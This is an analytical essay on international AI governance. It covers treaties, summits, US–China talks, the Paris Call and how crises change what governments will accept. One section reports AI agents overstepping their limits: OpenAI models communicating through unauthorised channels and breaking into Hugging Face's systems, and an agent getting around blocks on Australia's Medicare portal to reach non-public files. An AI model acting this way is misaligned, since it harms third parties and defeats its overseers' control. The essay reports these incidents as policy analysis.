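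The disagreement over companies reflected domestic law. President Biden could direct how federal agencies used AI, but Congress had not authorised him to regulate developers generally, so American negotiators could accept binding rules only for public bodies and companies working for them. The European Commission had wanted the treaty to cover companies by default, but it could give way because the EU's own AI Act would bind them regardless of the treaty.

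The two sides reversed roles on national security. American officials wanted the treaty to cover it, partly so that governments with poor human rights records could not join without accepting limits on their security services. EU member states regarded security as their own responsibility, and the Commission had no mandate to include it. The treaty therefore excludes any use of AI for spying or defence, although its text says such uses should still respect international law.

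These concessions left a treaty that was legally binding but required little. According to Hoxtell, American companies expected no new rules from it, and those operating in Europe already faced the AI Act. The July 2023 draft replaced the specific individual rights in earlier drafts, such as the right to have a person review an AI system's decision, with broader duties on governments. After negotiators circulated it, attendance by private-sector representatives fell considerably.

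The treaty's weak terms attracted signatures, but it has not yet entered into force. By 23 October 2026 it had 21 signatories, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. They include the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and the EU, but not China. Only the EU has ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so the treaty still needs four more, including those three.

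According to the database, Norway has said it will apply the treaty's principles to private companies, the EU that it will do so through the AI Act, and Ukraine that it will take "other appropriate measures". The other 18 signatories have not yet declared their choice, which they must do by the time they ratify.

*Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports an explanation by the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law" because its form is binding but governments have so far used it mainly to express support. Signing improves a government's reputation at once. Ratifying takes parliamentary time and would help set up a conference of members that could monitor compliance and gradually define the convention's broad terms. Governments may be wary of that while their competitors are not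 bound by the convention. Even before ratifying, signatories have a duty under general treaty law not to defeat the convention's purpose.

A stricter text might have won even fewer supporters, so the outcome does not prove the concessions were a mistake. But easy terms are not enough to bring a treaty into force quickly. The Paris Agreement also let each country set its own targets, and it got the 55 ratifications it needed in less than a year, helped by leaders who made it a priority. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us about global AI* infers from the exemptions that future UN efforts may not produce a binding treaty. That is plausible for rules on military AI, though the Council of Europe never had to bargain with China, which might have wanted different things.

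### Does a weak agreement lead to a stronger one?

Supporters of modest agreements call them a first step. Sceptics fear that they use up political will, because leaders can claim success and the public stops paying attention.

The partial nuclear test ban of 1963 is good evidence for the sceptics. Much of the public campaign against testing had focused on radioactive fallout, which the treaty greatly reduced by moving American and Soviet tests underground. Public pressure then faded, and 33 years passed before governments signed a comprehensive ban. But a dispute over inspections had already blocked a comprehensive ban, so holding out for one might have allowed the fallout to continue. The Mediterranean Action Plan did worse. According to Downs and colleagues, negotiators reached consensus by removing any meaningful restriction on dumping, and pollution increased.

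World trade rules developed in the opposite direction. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade began in 1947 with 23 countries and weak means of settling disputes, and its members authorised retaliation only once. Over repeated rounds of talks they lowered tariffs and admitted more countries, and in 1995 they created the World Trade Organization, where retaliation is authorised almost automatically. The change took almost half a century, and the loss of the appeals body has since undone part of it. The Montreal Protocol's obligations grew stronger much faster, as substitutes for the banned chemicals became available.

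A weak agreement can also lead to a stronger one. In May 1996, governments tightened an existing agreement on landmines but stopped short of a ban. Disappointment with that result prompted separate talks led by Canada, which began that autumn and produced a ban within a year, though without the main military powers.

In the cases where the original members later accepted stricter rules, governments kept meeting, could measure whether the rules were working, and expected further limits to become easier to accept or to bring benefits of their own. An AI agreement could include regular meetings and measurement. Limits on AI are much less certain to become easier to accept, since each improvement in AI may increase what governments give up by stopping. A modest agreement could still prepare for stricter ones if it started work that takes years, such as counting chips, training inspectors and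 building secure verification equipment. A declaration that only restated shared principles would leave all of that work to later negotiators.

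## How crises change what governments will accept

Governments sometimes agree, within months of a disaster, to rules they had shown little interest in for years. The political scientist John Kingdon explained such reversals in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), after more than 200 interviews about American health and transport policy. He found that policy tends to change when officials recognise a problem, specialists have a workable solution ready, and politicians have a reason to act at the same time. He called these opportunities policy windows and found that most close quickly. A disaster can draw attention to the problem and give politicians a reason to act, but it rarely produces a solution.

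### How a shock changes the calculation

In the earlier example of two racing states, a state does better by racing if it thinks the risk of catastrophe from one state racing alone is below 6%. Suppose its officials think there is a 20% chance that AI is very dangerous, in which case that risk is 20%, and an 80% chance that AI is fairly safe, in which case it is 2%. Their average estimate is 5.6%, so they race.

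Then an incident occurs that is three times as likely if AI is very dangerous as if it is not. The officials should now put the chance that AI is very dangerous at 43%, which raises their average estimate of the risk to 9.7%. Restraint becomes the better choice as long as the other state also holds back. An incident that was equally likely whether or not AI is very dangerous should not change their estimate, however alarming it looked.

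A shock may also lead voters at home who already favoured limits on AI to start choosing candidates on that basis, and legislators may see more danger in having no agreement. A leader who used to oppose limits can say that circumstances have changed, which is easier than admitting a mistake.

The effects of a crisis fade. The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1972 that public interest in a problem usually falls once people realise what solving it would cost. If public interest halved every six months, one-sixteenth of it would remain after a government had spent two years drafting an agreement.

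### Four shocks and what followed

| Shock | What was ready | Who led | Result | Time from shock to agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bombings, August 1945 | A detailed American plan by March 1946 | The United States | Deadlock | None reached |
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Proposals for faster communication | The United States and the Soviet Union | Hotline | Under 8 months |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Two sets of IAEA guidelines | The IAEA, with Soviet support | Two conventions | 5 months |
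| COVID-19, January 2020 | Health regulations, but no general system for sharing vaccines | Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) | Agreement with a key annex missing | Over 5 years |

**The Baruch Plan.** In its first resolution, in January 1946, the UN General Assembly voted unanimously to set up a commission on eliminating atomic weapons. American officials and scientists then proposed an international authority that would own or control uranium mines and dangerous nuclear plants everywhere. Any such plant under national control would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to guess what the government meant to do with it. Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had appointed as negotiator, presented a revised version in June.

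The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about whether disarmament or control should come first. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the system of control was working. The Soviet Union would therefore have had to open its territory and give up its own bomb project while the Americans were still armed. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the weapons first, destroying them within three months, and arranging control afterward. The Americans would then have had to disarm before they could check whether the Soviets were building a bomb.

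The United States and the Soviet Union also disagreed about the veto held by permanent members of the UN Security Council. Baruch insisted that no state should be able to veto punishment for breaking the atomic agreement. American allies outnumbered Soviet ones at the UN, so Moscow had reason to see majority voting as American control. Dean Acheson, the US official who had overseen the original plan, thought Baruch's demand pointless, since punishing a great power would mean war whatever the voting rules were. The commission approved the plan by ten votes to none in December 1946, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and without Soviet agreement the plan never took effect. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

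Governments learned from Hiroshima both how dangerous the bomb was and how much it was worth having. Stalin expanded the Soviet bomb project within weeks. In the two-state example, if the incident that raised the estimated risk to 9.7% also raised the value of winning from 100 to 150, the threshold for restraint would rise from 6% to 11%, and the state would keep racing. Many historians doubt that Stalin would have accepted any terms that kept him from getting a bomb.

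During the Cuban missile crisis, Washington needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's most important messages. American diplomats had already suggested better emergency communications at disarmament talks in April 1962. The two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, known as the hotline, on 20 June 1963, a few weeks before they signed the partial test ban, and it was working by the end of August. They used it during the Six-Day War of 1967. Neither side gave up any weapons as part of the agreement, and the Soviet Union later greatly expanded its missile force.

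**The Chernobyl conventions.** After a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing in public for two days, until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. The IAEA had published guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985, but they were voluntary. Mikhail Gorbachev, whose government had suffered for its secrecy, called in May for an international warning system. Government experts turned the guidelines into two draft conventions in about four weeks that summer. States adopted both on 26 September, and the one on notification entered into force a month later.

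The notification convention requires a state to warn others of an accident that could spread significant radiation across a border. It does not require states to report accidents with nuclear weapons, and it does not cover how to build a safe reactor. Governments did not adopt a convention on reactor safety until 1994, and it relies on members reviewing each other's reports, with no penalties.

**The pandemic agreement.** COVID-19 killed far more people than Chernobyl, yet WHO members did not adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025. They got the votes only by postponing the most contentious details, according to KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026). Those details concern an annex on sharing pathogens and the products developed from them. Wealthy countries want scientists to get data on new pathogens quickly and easily, as they did when Chinese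 researchers published the virus's genome in January 2020. Poorer countries, which waited for vaccines while rich ones bought several doses per person, want a guarantee of vaccines, drugs and tests in return for their data. Some would also restrict the pathogen database to users who sign a contract with the WHO.

The agreement is not yet in force, and despite KBIA's headline, governments have only adopted it. They cannot consider ratifying it until they adopt the annex, according to Hindustan Times' *WHO chief seeks early adoption of pathogen access system*. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that they missed their original target of May 2026 and recommitted in November to finishing by May 2027. The urgency seems to have gone. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that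 several delegations at the September talks saw no reason to rush. He was writing for Third World Network, which campaigns for poorer countries, but his account fits the pace of the talks.

Preparation alone cannot explain these results, because the Americans had a detailed plan in 1946. The two quick agreements also committed governments to little beyond communication and voluntary help, whereas the Baruch Plan would have taken a decisive weapon away from one country and kept another from getting it. Four cases are too few to separate the effect of having a draft from the effect of asking for less.

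### What AI did in the incidents of 2026

The best-documented incident is the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 16 July 2026 the company announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI said its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

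OpenAI says it was testing the models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards, and that an unreleased research model was mainly responsible. The models communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure, reached the internet and got into other organisations' systems. At OpenAI's request, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of how the agents worked together. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes earlier signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The public depends largely on OpenAI's own report for information about those signs.

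After the attack, OpenAI reviewed its models' past behaviour and found the earlier Australian breach. On 18 June, one of its agents was researching public spending on medicines when a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, blocked it from some information. The agent got around the blocks and reached non-public files. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the files contained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Australian ministers described the direct effects as minor.

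Much less is known about the attack that forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take online services down in late November. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that the attack's speed and nature indicated the use of AI tools, then said the government was "confirming" this. His office said only that the evidence "suggested" it. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials have not named a suspect, said which agency made the assessment, or explained whether AI helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself.

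Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. These attacks exploit old weaknesses, but faster, more persistently and more cheaply, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026). Burnham told MPs that the centre had received more reports of such attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of that increase may be because victims are looking harder for signs of AI.

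### Which government actions officials linked to them

Australia's response is the clearest case. On 10 November its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that AI companies would have to report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, tying the requirement directly to the OpenAI breach. His government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered after the breach. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that a new regulator would be able to penalise companies that refused independent checks of their models. The review also suggested a new offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from doing harm.

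These plans are not yet law. In September an assistant minister expected to introduce a bill on AI safety standards by the end of the year, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that by November the date had moved to 2027. Resistance from developers does not seem to explain the delay, at least for the reporting rule, since OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament they would welcome one.

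The Australian government also used the breach to strengthen the case for joining more than 20 other countries in a September call for control of frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (2026).

British officials linked the attack on the pensions department mainly to domestic measures. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham ordered an investigation and a review of every department's cyber defences. The statement also includes a promise to pass a bill that would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. Ministers had already promised the bill before the attack, as CNA's *Britain to face more cyberattacks as AI adoption grows, minister says* (2025) shows. The government added an amendment committing it to review whether the bill should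 cover government services, which is a small change given that the attack was on a government service.

Burnham's plan for a Manchester Compact has other origins. He had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. In the transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he credits his four principles for the compact to the AI Security Institute and to conversations with AI companies and other leaders. The institute had written to him that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them, though it was "highly uncertain" about this. One commentator quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* thinks it took both the letter and the attack to make Burnham take AI seriously.

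The Hugging Face attack has had less visible effect on governments. In a letter published by the UK Parliament, a committee asked ministers whether voluntary commitments by AI companies were still enough, but the letter did not itself change policy. In VOA's report on the US–China incident channel, outside experts, not officials, connect the channel with the Hugging Face and Australian incidents. In September, about two months after the attack, President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to the Associated Press.

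### The case for drafting agreements in advance

Drafting rules before a crisis takes little effort compared with its possible benefits. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that before Washington and Beijing could warn each other of AI incidents, each would need rules requiring its own companies to report them. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to warrant a warning. Officials could settle much of this now, as the IAEA did before Chernobyl. They would have trouble doing so in the weeks after a disaster, when each government would be busy protecting itself.

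A draft will not help much if a shock drives governments apart. When Australia called for an independent inquiry into the origins of COVID-19 in April 2020, China responded with trade restrictions on Australian barley, wine and other goods. This kind of split is probably most likely after a deliberate attack, because the victim looks for an enemy. If Britain concluded that a foreign government had attacked its pensions department, it might spend more on AI for its own defence and trust that government less. An accident is easier to treat as a common problem, especially if the country responsible is open about it. Soviet scientists gave foreign experts a surprisingly frank account of Chernobyl in August 1986, while governments were preparing the conventions. An AI agreement could therefore include a procedure for joint investigation, to give governments some shared facts before they begin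 to blame each other, although this would do little about a rival's wish for the same powerful weapon.

Governments also tend to write rules for the disaster they have just had. Walayat Hussain of the Australian Catholic University told The Straits Times that Australia's planned AI standards "were for a different problem", because they dealt with data centres and copyright. The measures announced since then deal with breaches and cyber defence. They would not stop a company from letting AI build its own successors, the danger Burnham has emphasised most.

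Rules drafted before a crisis can also target the wrong danger. In 2011 WHO members adopted a system for sharing virus samples in return for vaccines, but it covered only influenza. It did not apply when a coronavirus caused the next pandemic. Broad powers to investigate incidents and near misses would be more likely to cover the next danger than a list of known dangers, although legislators may be reluctant to grant such powers.

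The most serious objection is that the shock may come too late. Burnham has acknowledged that the world cannot wait for the G20 summit in November 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The AI Security Institute also told him there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work for much more capable systems. Governments could improve nuclear safety after Chernobyl because the damage was limited, but they might have no chance to apply the lesson if people lost control of a far more capable AI system.

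Smaller incidents could persuade governments earlier. In the example above, three independent incidents, each one and a half times as likely if AI is very dangerous as if it isn't, should change officials' beliefs slightly more than the single large one did. But people may get used to small incidents, and ministers have reasons to play them down.

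## What governments have signed on advanced AI since 2023

Governments were signing texts on advanced AI well before the incidents of 2026. The table lists the main texts since November 2023, then two calls and a plan that have not yet become commitments. None is a treaty, and the field's one binding agreement, the Council of Europe's convention, does not yet have the ratifications it needs.

| Text | Who signed | Notable absentees | Duties on states | Duties on companies | Legal force and checks |
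|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Russia | Identify shared risks, develop national policies | None specific | Political; no checks |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, including the United States | China | Work on shared risk thresholds before the next summit | Separate safety pledges | Political; no checks |
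| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China | United States, United Kingdom | Follow broad principles | None | Political; no checks |
| UN resolution on a scientific panel and global dialogue, August 2025 | Adopted without a vote | None at adoption | None specific | None | Not binding; yearly scientific report |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations, including the United States and China | No leading AI power | Cooperate voluntarily on access and trust | Separate voluntary pledges | Political; no checks |
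| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | United States and China | All others, by design | Meet again by the end of November, set up a channel | None | Political, in separate statements; no checks |
| US–China understanding on military AI, November 2026 | Trump and Xi, by the US account | All others, by design | Keep a person involved in major operations | None | Oral; no checks |
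| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Six states on most lists, nine on one | United States, China | Build a common testing framework, protect whistleblowers | Disclose risks, be able to shut models down | Political; some published test results |
| *Call:* control of frontier AI models, September 2026 | Australia and more than 20 others | – | None yet | None yet | None |
| *Call:* Bridgetown summit, November 2026 | – | – | A UN risk framework, still to be negotiated | None yet | None |
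| *Plan:* Manchester Compact, for November 2027 | Nobody yet | – | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

### Four summits and two UN bodies

At the first AI safety summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park, the United States and China both accepted that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm and promised to work with others to understand the risks. On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU agreed with leading companies that governments should help test models before release. China was not in that group, but British officials decided who attended the session, so its absence does not prove that it refused to join.

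At Seoul six months later, ministers agreed to develop proposals for the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe, in time for the next summit. That summit met in Paris in February 2025 and produced no thresholds. France had broadened the agenda to jobs, energy use and access, and the United States had a new president. Vice President JD Vance warned the meeting against excessive regulation, and his government did not sign the summit's statement. Britain did not sign either, but it objected that the statement gave too little practical clarity and avoided hard questions about national security.

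The United States rejoined the signatories for the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026, which is mostly about spreading the benefits of AI and describes its initiatives as voluntary.

The UN has moved slowly but has created standing bodies. Its members agreed in September 2024 to set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. The General Assembly founded both in August 2025 and appointed the panel's 40 experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the United States called the panel an overreach. The experts assess research on non-military AI and are not allowed to tell governments what to do. The dialogue is an annual meeting, and its first two hosts are Geneva and New York.

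The advisory panel's founding resolution came 11 months after the promise to create it, and its experts were appointed six months later. The summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, has called for a UN framework on AI risk. At the same pace, that framework would be formally established in October 2027 and staffed in April 2028. It would probably take longer if it required more of governments than an advisory panel does.

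### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Diplomats and technology officials compared views on risk, and the Chinese side objected to American restrictions, according to Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). No second round followed, but at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 the two governments agreed to resume the talks, as Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Former American officials told Chow that the talks would also show Washington China's progress and weaknesses, which is a reason for Beijing to be guarded.

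The only texts of the September agreement are separate summaries by the US and Chinese governments. The US wording below comes from Stan (2026), *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, and the Chinese wording comes from Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：中美11月AI对话可聚焦风险分类分级标准等议题* and Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

| Point | United States | China |
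|---|---|---|
| Name | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| First session | Not mentioned | Already took place during trade talks in September |
| Next session | "By November 2026" | In November; before the end of November |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For AI incidents |

The two versions are close. The difference in names would matter only if someone later read "super intelligence" in its usual, narrower sense and argued that the channel did not cover an accident with an ordinary model.

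The two governments differ more on what the dialogue is for. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Guo Jiakun of China's foreign ministry called it an "important pathway" for AI that benefits everyone, and wants the UN at the centre of global rules, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. Lianhe Zaobao reports that four days after the agreement came out, Trump said he did not want to govern AI together with Xi because that would make it harder for American companies to build better products than Chinese ones.

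Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue. Both are much more senior than the officials who met in Geneva, so they can settle more. But because they also run the trade talks, a quarrel over tariffs or chips could stop the AI talks too.

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the US-China AI dialogue's purpose on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and to discuss how to keep them under human control. None of these steps would limit what either country builds. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), suggests that the two countries should next discuss what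 developers must do before releasing a system.

It is unclear whether the November round took place. Bessent had said that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November would advance the dialogue, but *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in Taiwan's United Daily News, reported that the two sides had set the round itself for 27 November. No public report confirms that they met that day. The round was the only dated promise in either summary, so missing the date would be a small bad sign.

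### What a working incident channel needs

A channel first needs the domestic reporting rules that technology policy specialist Paul Triolo called for. The United States has no federal law that requires AI developers to report serious incidents. California's 2025 law gives large developers 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. A reporting rule would not have produced a quick warning about the Medicare breach in June, because OpenAI did not find out until August.

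Notification also requires a threshold for which incidents count. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the September agreement specified neither this threshold nor what a notice would contain. Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger was an autonomous agent breaking into websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who also spoke to VOA, expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

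Suppose that 40 incidents a year meet Triolo's test and two meet Chan's. Under Triolo's lower threshold, each government would send a warning about every nine days. That would reveal a good deal about its companies' failures, and the other side might stop paying attention. Under Chan's higher threshold, most warnings would come after the harm was done. A graded scale could address this by putting routine incidents in a monthly summary and reserving immediate calls for the worst.

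Someone also has to answer when the other side calls. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the two militaries had had a direct line since 2008. Triolo thinks the AI channel would need its own technical staff. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government had said publicly who would staff it, or what would happen after an alert. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that word of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both presidents quickly, so the staff would also need a fast way to reach them.

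Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster, has gone further than anything Washington has published. Its article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* argues that China and the United States should grade risks together, then agree on which incidents to report, how fast and with what information. It also calls for consequences for a side that fails to report. State media would be unlikely to float this proposal if Beijing found it unacceptable, though it is not an official position. Yuyuan Tantian cites people familiar with the negotiations who say that September left little time for detail. It also quotes Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who suggests that his state could go first while Washington moves slowly. California could share its methods, but it cannot commit the United States.

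Even with a well-staffed channel, a careless government would have trouble convincing another that its agent acted by accident, because an attacker would say the same thing. The recipient would want logs or other evidence, which could expose how the model works. Triolo similarly says that the channel's durability depends on how well it protects sensitive information.

By mid-November the channel had been delayed seven weeks, which is unremarkable given that the 1963 hotline took about ten weeks to open. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, thinks September's results may be close to the most the relationship allows. If he is right, the realistic next step is to fill in these details rather than seek a broader agreement.

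### The unwritten understanding on military AI

The Chinese account of the Shenzhen understanding on keeping people involved in military decisions is vaguer than Bessent's. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua said Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI "under human control". Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the foreign ministry's summary did not mention limits on military systems.

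In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written summaries. The newer promise is much broader, covering every major operation, but the only evidence for it is one government's account.

The United States and China have not defined their terms. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that they would have to decide which operations are major and how much human participation is enough. In a campaign of 200 strikes, one general could approve the whole plan or an officer could approve each target, and both would fit Bessent's words. An outsider could not check which had happened, because the evidence would be inside military command systems that no country opens to a rival.

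### The Paris Call

The Paris Call places more demands on its signatories than the summit texts do, and it addresses both companies and governments. The Government of the Netherlands published the full text as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which is more cautiously worded than the headlines about it.

| Subject | What the text promises | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | "Strict compliance", with outside evaluation | National authorities choose or recognise the standards |
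| Independent testing | Developers will support it | "Where appropriate", and consistent with existing practice |
| Shutdown | Developers will be able to halt their models, even during training and internal use | Firm, but only for operations "within their control" |
| Stripping safeguards out of open models | Developers "acknowledge" the risk | No duty to prevent it |
| Test results | Publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and a shared repository | Fairly firm, with no date |
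| Incident reports | Signatories "recognize the value" of better sharing | They will explore whether a new mechanism would help |
| Whistleblowers | Governments will offer safe, confidential channels | Firm, with no date |
| Liability for large-scale damage | Governments "recognize the need" for clear law | No duty to pass one |

The shutdown promise is most useful when companies run models on their own servers, since it covers systems the public never sees. It does little about open models, because a developer cannot shut down copies that others have downloaded.

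The text does not include Seoul's idea of common risk thresholds. Signatories will develop a shared way of measuring danger, but the text does not say how much is too much. Stanciuc counts this among its main gaps, along with the lack of any means of enforcement, which CeSIA criticised. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) adds that the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties.

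The Canadian government's list has six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. According to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), the list also has ten companies and four other organisations, including LawZero, the AI safety group founded by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

More governments took part in the meeting than signed. ABC Color reports that the leaders of Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone joined, as did Bessent for the United States and representatives of the UN and the OECD. Libnanews reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that countries could monitor models in different ways.

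The Dutch government's version names nine states, adding those three. The Call is open to new signatories, so it may have grown from six to nine within a day. Alternatively, the Dutch government may have copied the list of participants instead of the list of signatories. The second explanation is quite plausible, because the Dutch page dates all nine signatures to 9 November, and both Stanciuc and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* counted only six afterwards.

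Of the companies with the most capable models, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Call, while Google, Meta and xAI did not. France got American developers to accept commitments that their own government had not, which is unusual. The arrangement is fragile because the Call relies on oversight by national authorities, and the US government has not agreed to oversee anything under it. BetaKit doubts how much the commitments can achieve without the United States and China.

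### The institutes that would do the testing

Governments that promise to test AI models need experts who can do it. Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute around the time of the Bletchley summit, and others followed. In November 2024, the institutes or equivalent offices of Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU formed a network. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name omits the word "safety", which the American and British institutes had already dropped from their own names.

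The network's main work is to make tests comparable. In its first joint exercise, institutes from three countries tested the same Meta model and found that small differences in method could change the results. A common risk scale would be of little use if the same model were rated "high" risk in London and "medium" in Tokyo, so tests have to be comparable before any agreement attaches consequences to their results. The Paris Call gives the network a role.

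The institutes depend on companies for access to models. The Business Times' *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US* cites reports that Anthropic withheld its latest model from the British institute, which has the strongest reputation of the group but had no power to demand access. China is outside the network, although several Chinese research bodies united in 2025 as a counterpart to the foreign institutes. If Bessent's exchange of testing methods goes ahead, it could be the first regular official link between the two groups.

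The network has survived changes of government that ended other commitments. The United States stayed in the network under Trump but rejected the Paris summit statement and voted against the UN panel. Nearly every government that can contribute to technical cooperation seems willing to accept it when each remains free to ignore the results.

### Britain's plan for Manchester

NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* (2026) reports that Andy Burnham promised the UN in September 2026 that Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek "a single set of global principles and standards". By the end of November this had become the proposed Manchester Compact, which has four principles: people should be able to control AI systems and intervene, developers should report risks and incidents, independent experts should assess how companies manage risk, and the public should benefit.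 According to IBTimes UK, the leaders would sign it on 27–28 November 2027, and the AI Security Institute is due to propose technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026.

Few people know yet what form the compact will take, according to Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which summarises reporting by Politico. Burnham is unlikely to push for it in Miami, where Trump is the host, and will probably begin with private talks. Politico's sources describe something like a "coalition of the willing", led by middle powers. Such a coalition is a sensible retreat from a single global standard, because the Trump administration has asked the G20 not to govern AI.

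Governments could adopt a compact without the United States. G20 leaders adopted a declaration in Johannesburg in 2025 even though the United States boycotted the summit. But the three principles that put duties on developers would lack the support of the government with power over most of those developers.

### Do signatures fall as duties rise?

Agreements with fewer obligations appear to attract more signatories. Among the declarations of principle, Bletchley's attracted 28 signatories, Paris's about 60 and New Delhi's 88. Seoul's plan for thresholds attracted 27, and the Paris Call, which has a longer list of duties, attracted six or nine.

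Much of this pattern comes from who attended each meeting. Britain invited a small group to Bletchley, while India invited a very large one to New Delhi, and the New Delhi total also includes organisations. The Paris Call came out of one meeting of about 50 people and is only weeks old. The Council of Europe's convention, the most formal of the texts, has 21 signatories, more than the Call.

Comparing commitments made at the same summit avoids part of the problem of comparing different summits. At Bletchley, 28 countries signed the declaration, and ten backed testing AI models before release. At Seoul, China attended but did not sign the plan to set risk thresholds. Both cases suggest that governments are less willing to back more specific commitments, but two cases are very few, and the difference at Bletchley may only reflect who was invited.

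Changes of government also explain some of the differences in who signed. The United States signed at Bletchley and Seoul under Biden but refused in Paris three weeks after Trump took office, although the Paris text was less demanding than Seoul's. A year later, the same administration accepted the New Delhi text. Britain refused to sign in Paris because it wanted a firmer text, which runs against the pattern of weaker texts attracting more signatures. Removing duties from the Paris text therefore might not have won back either country.

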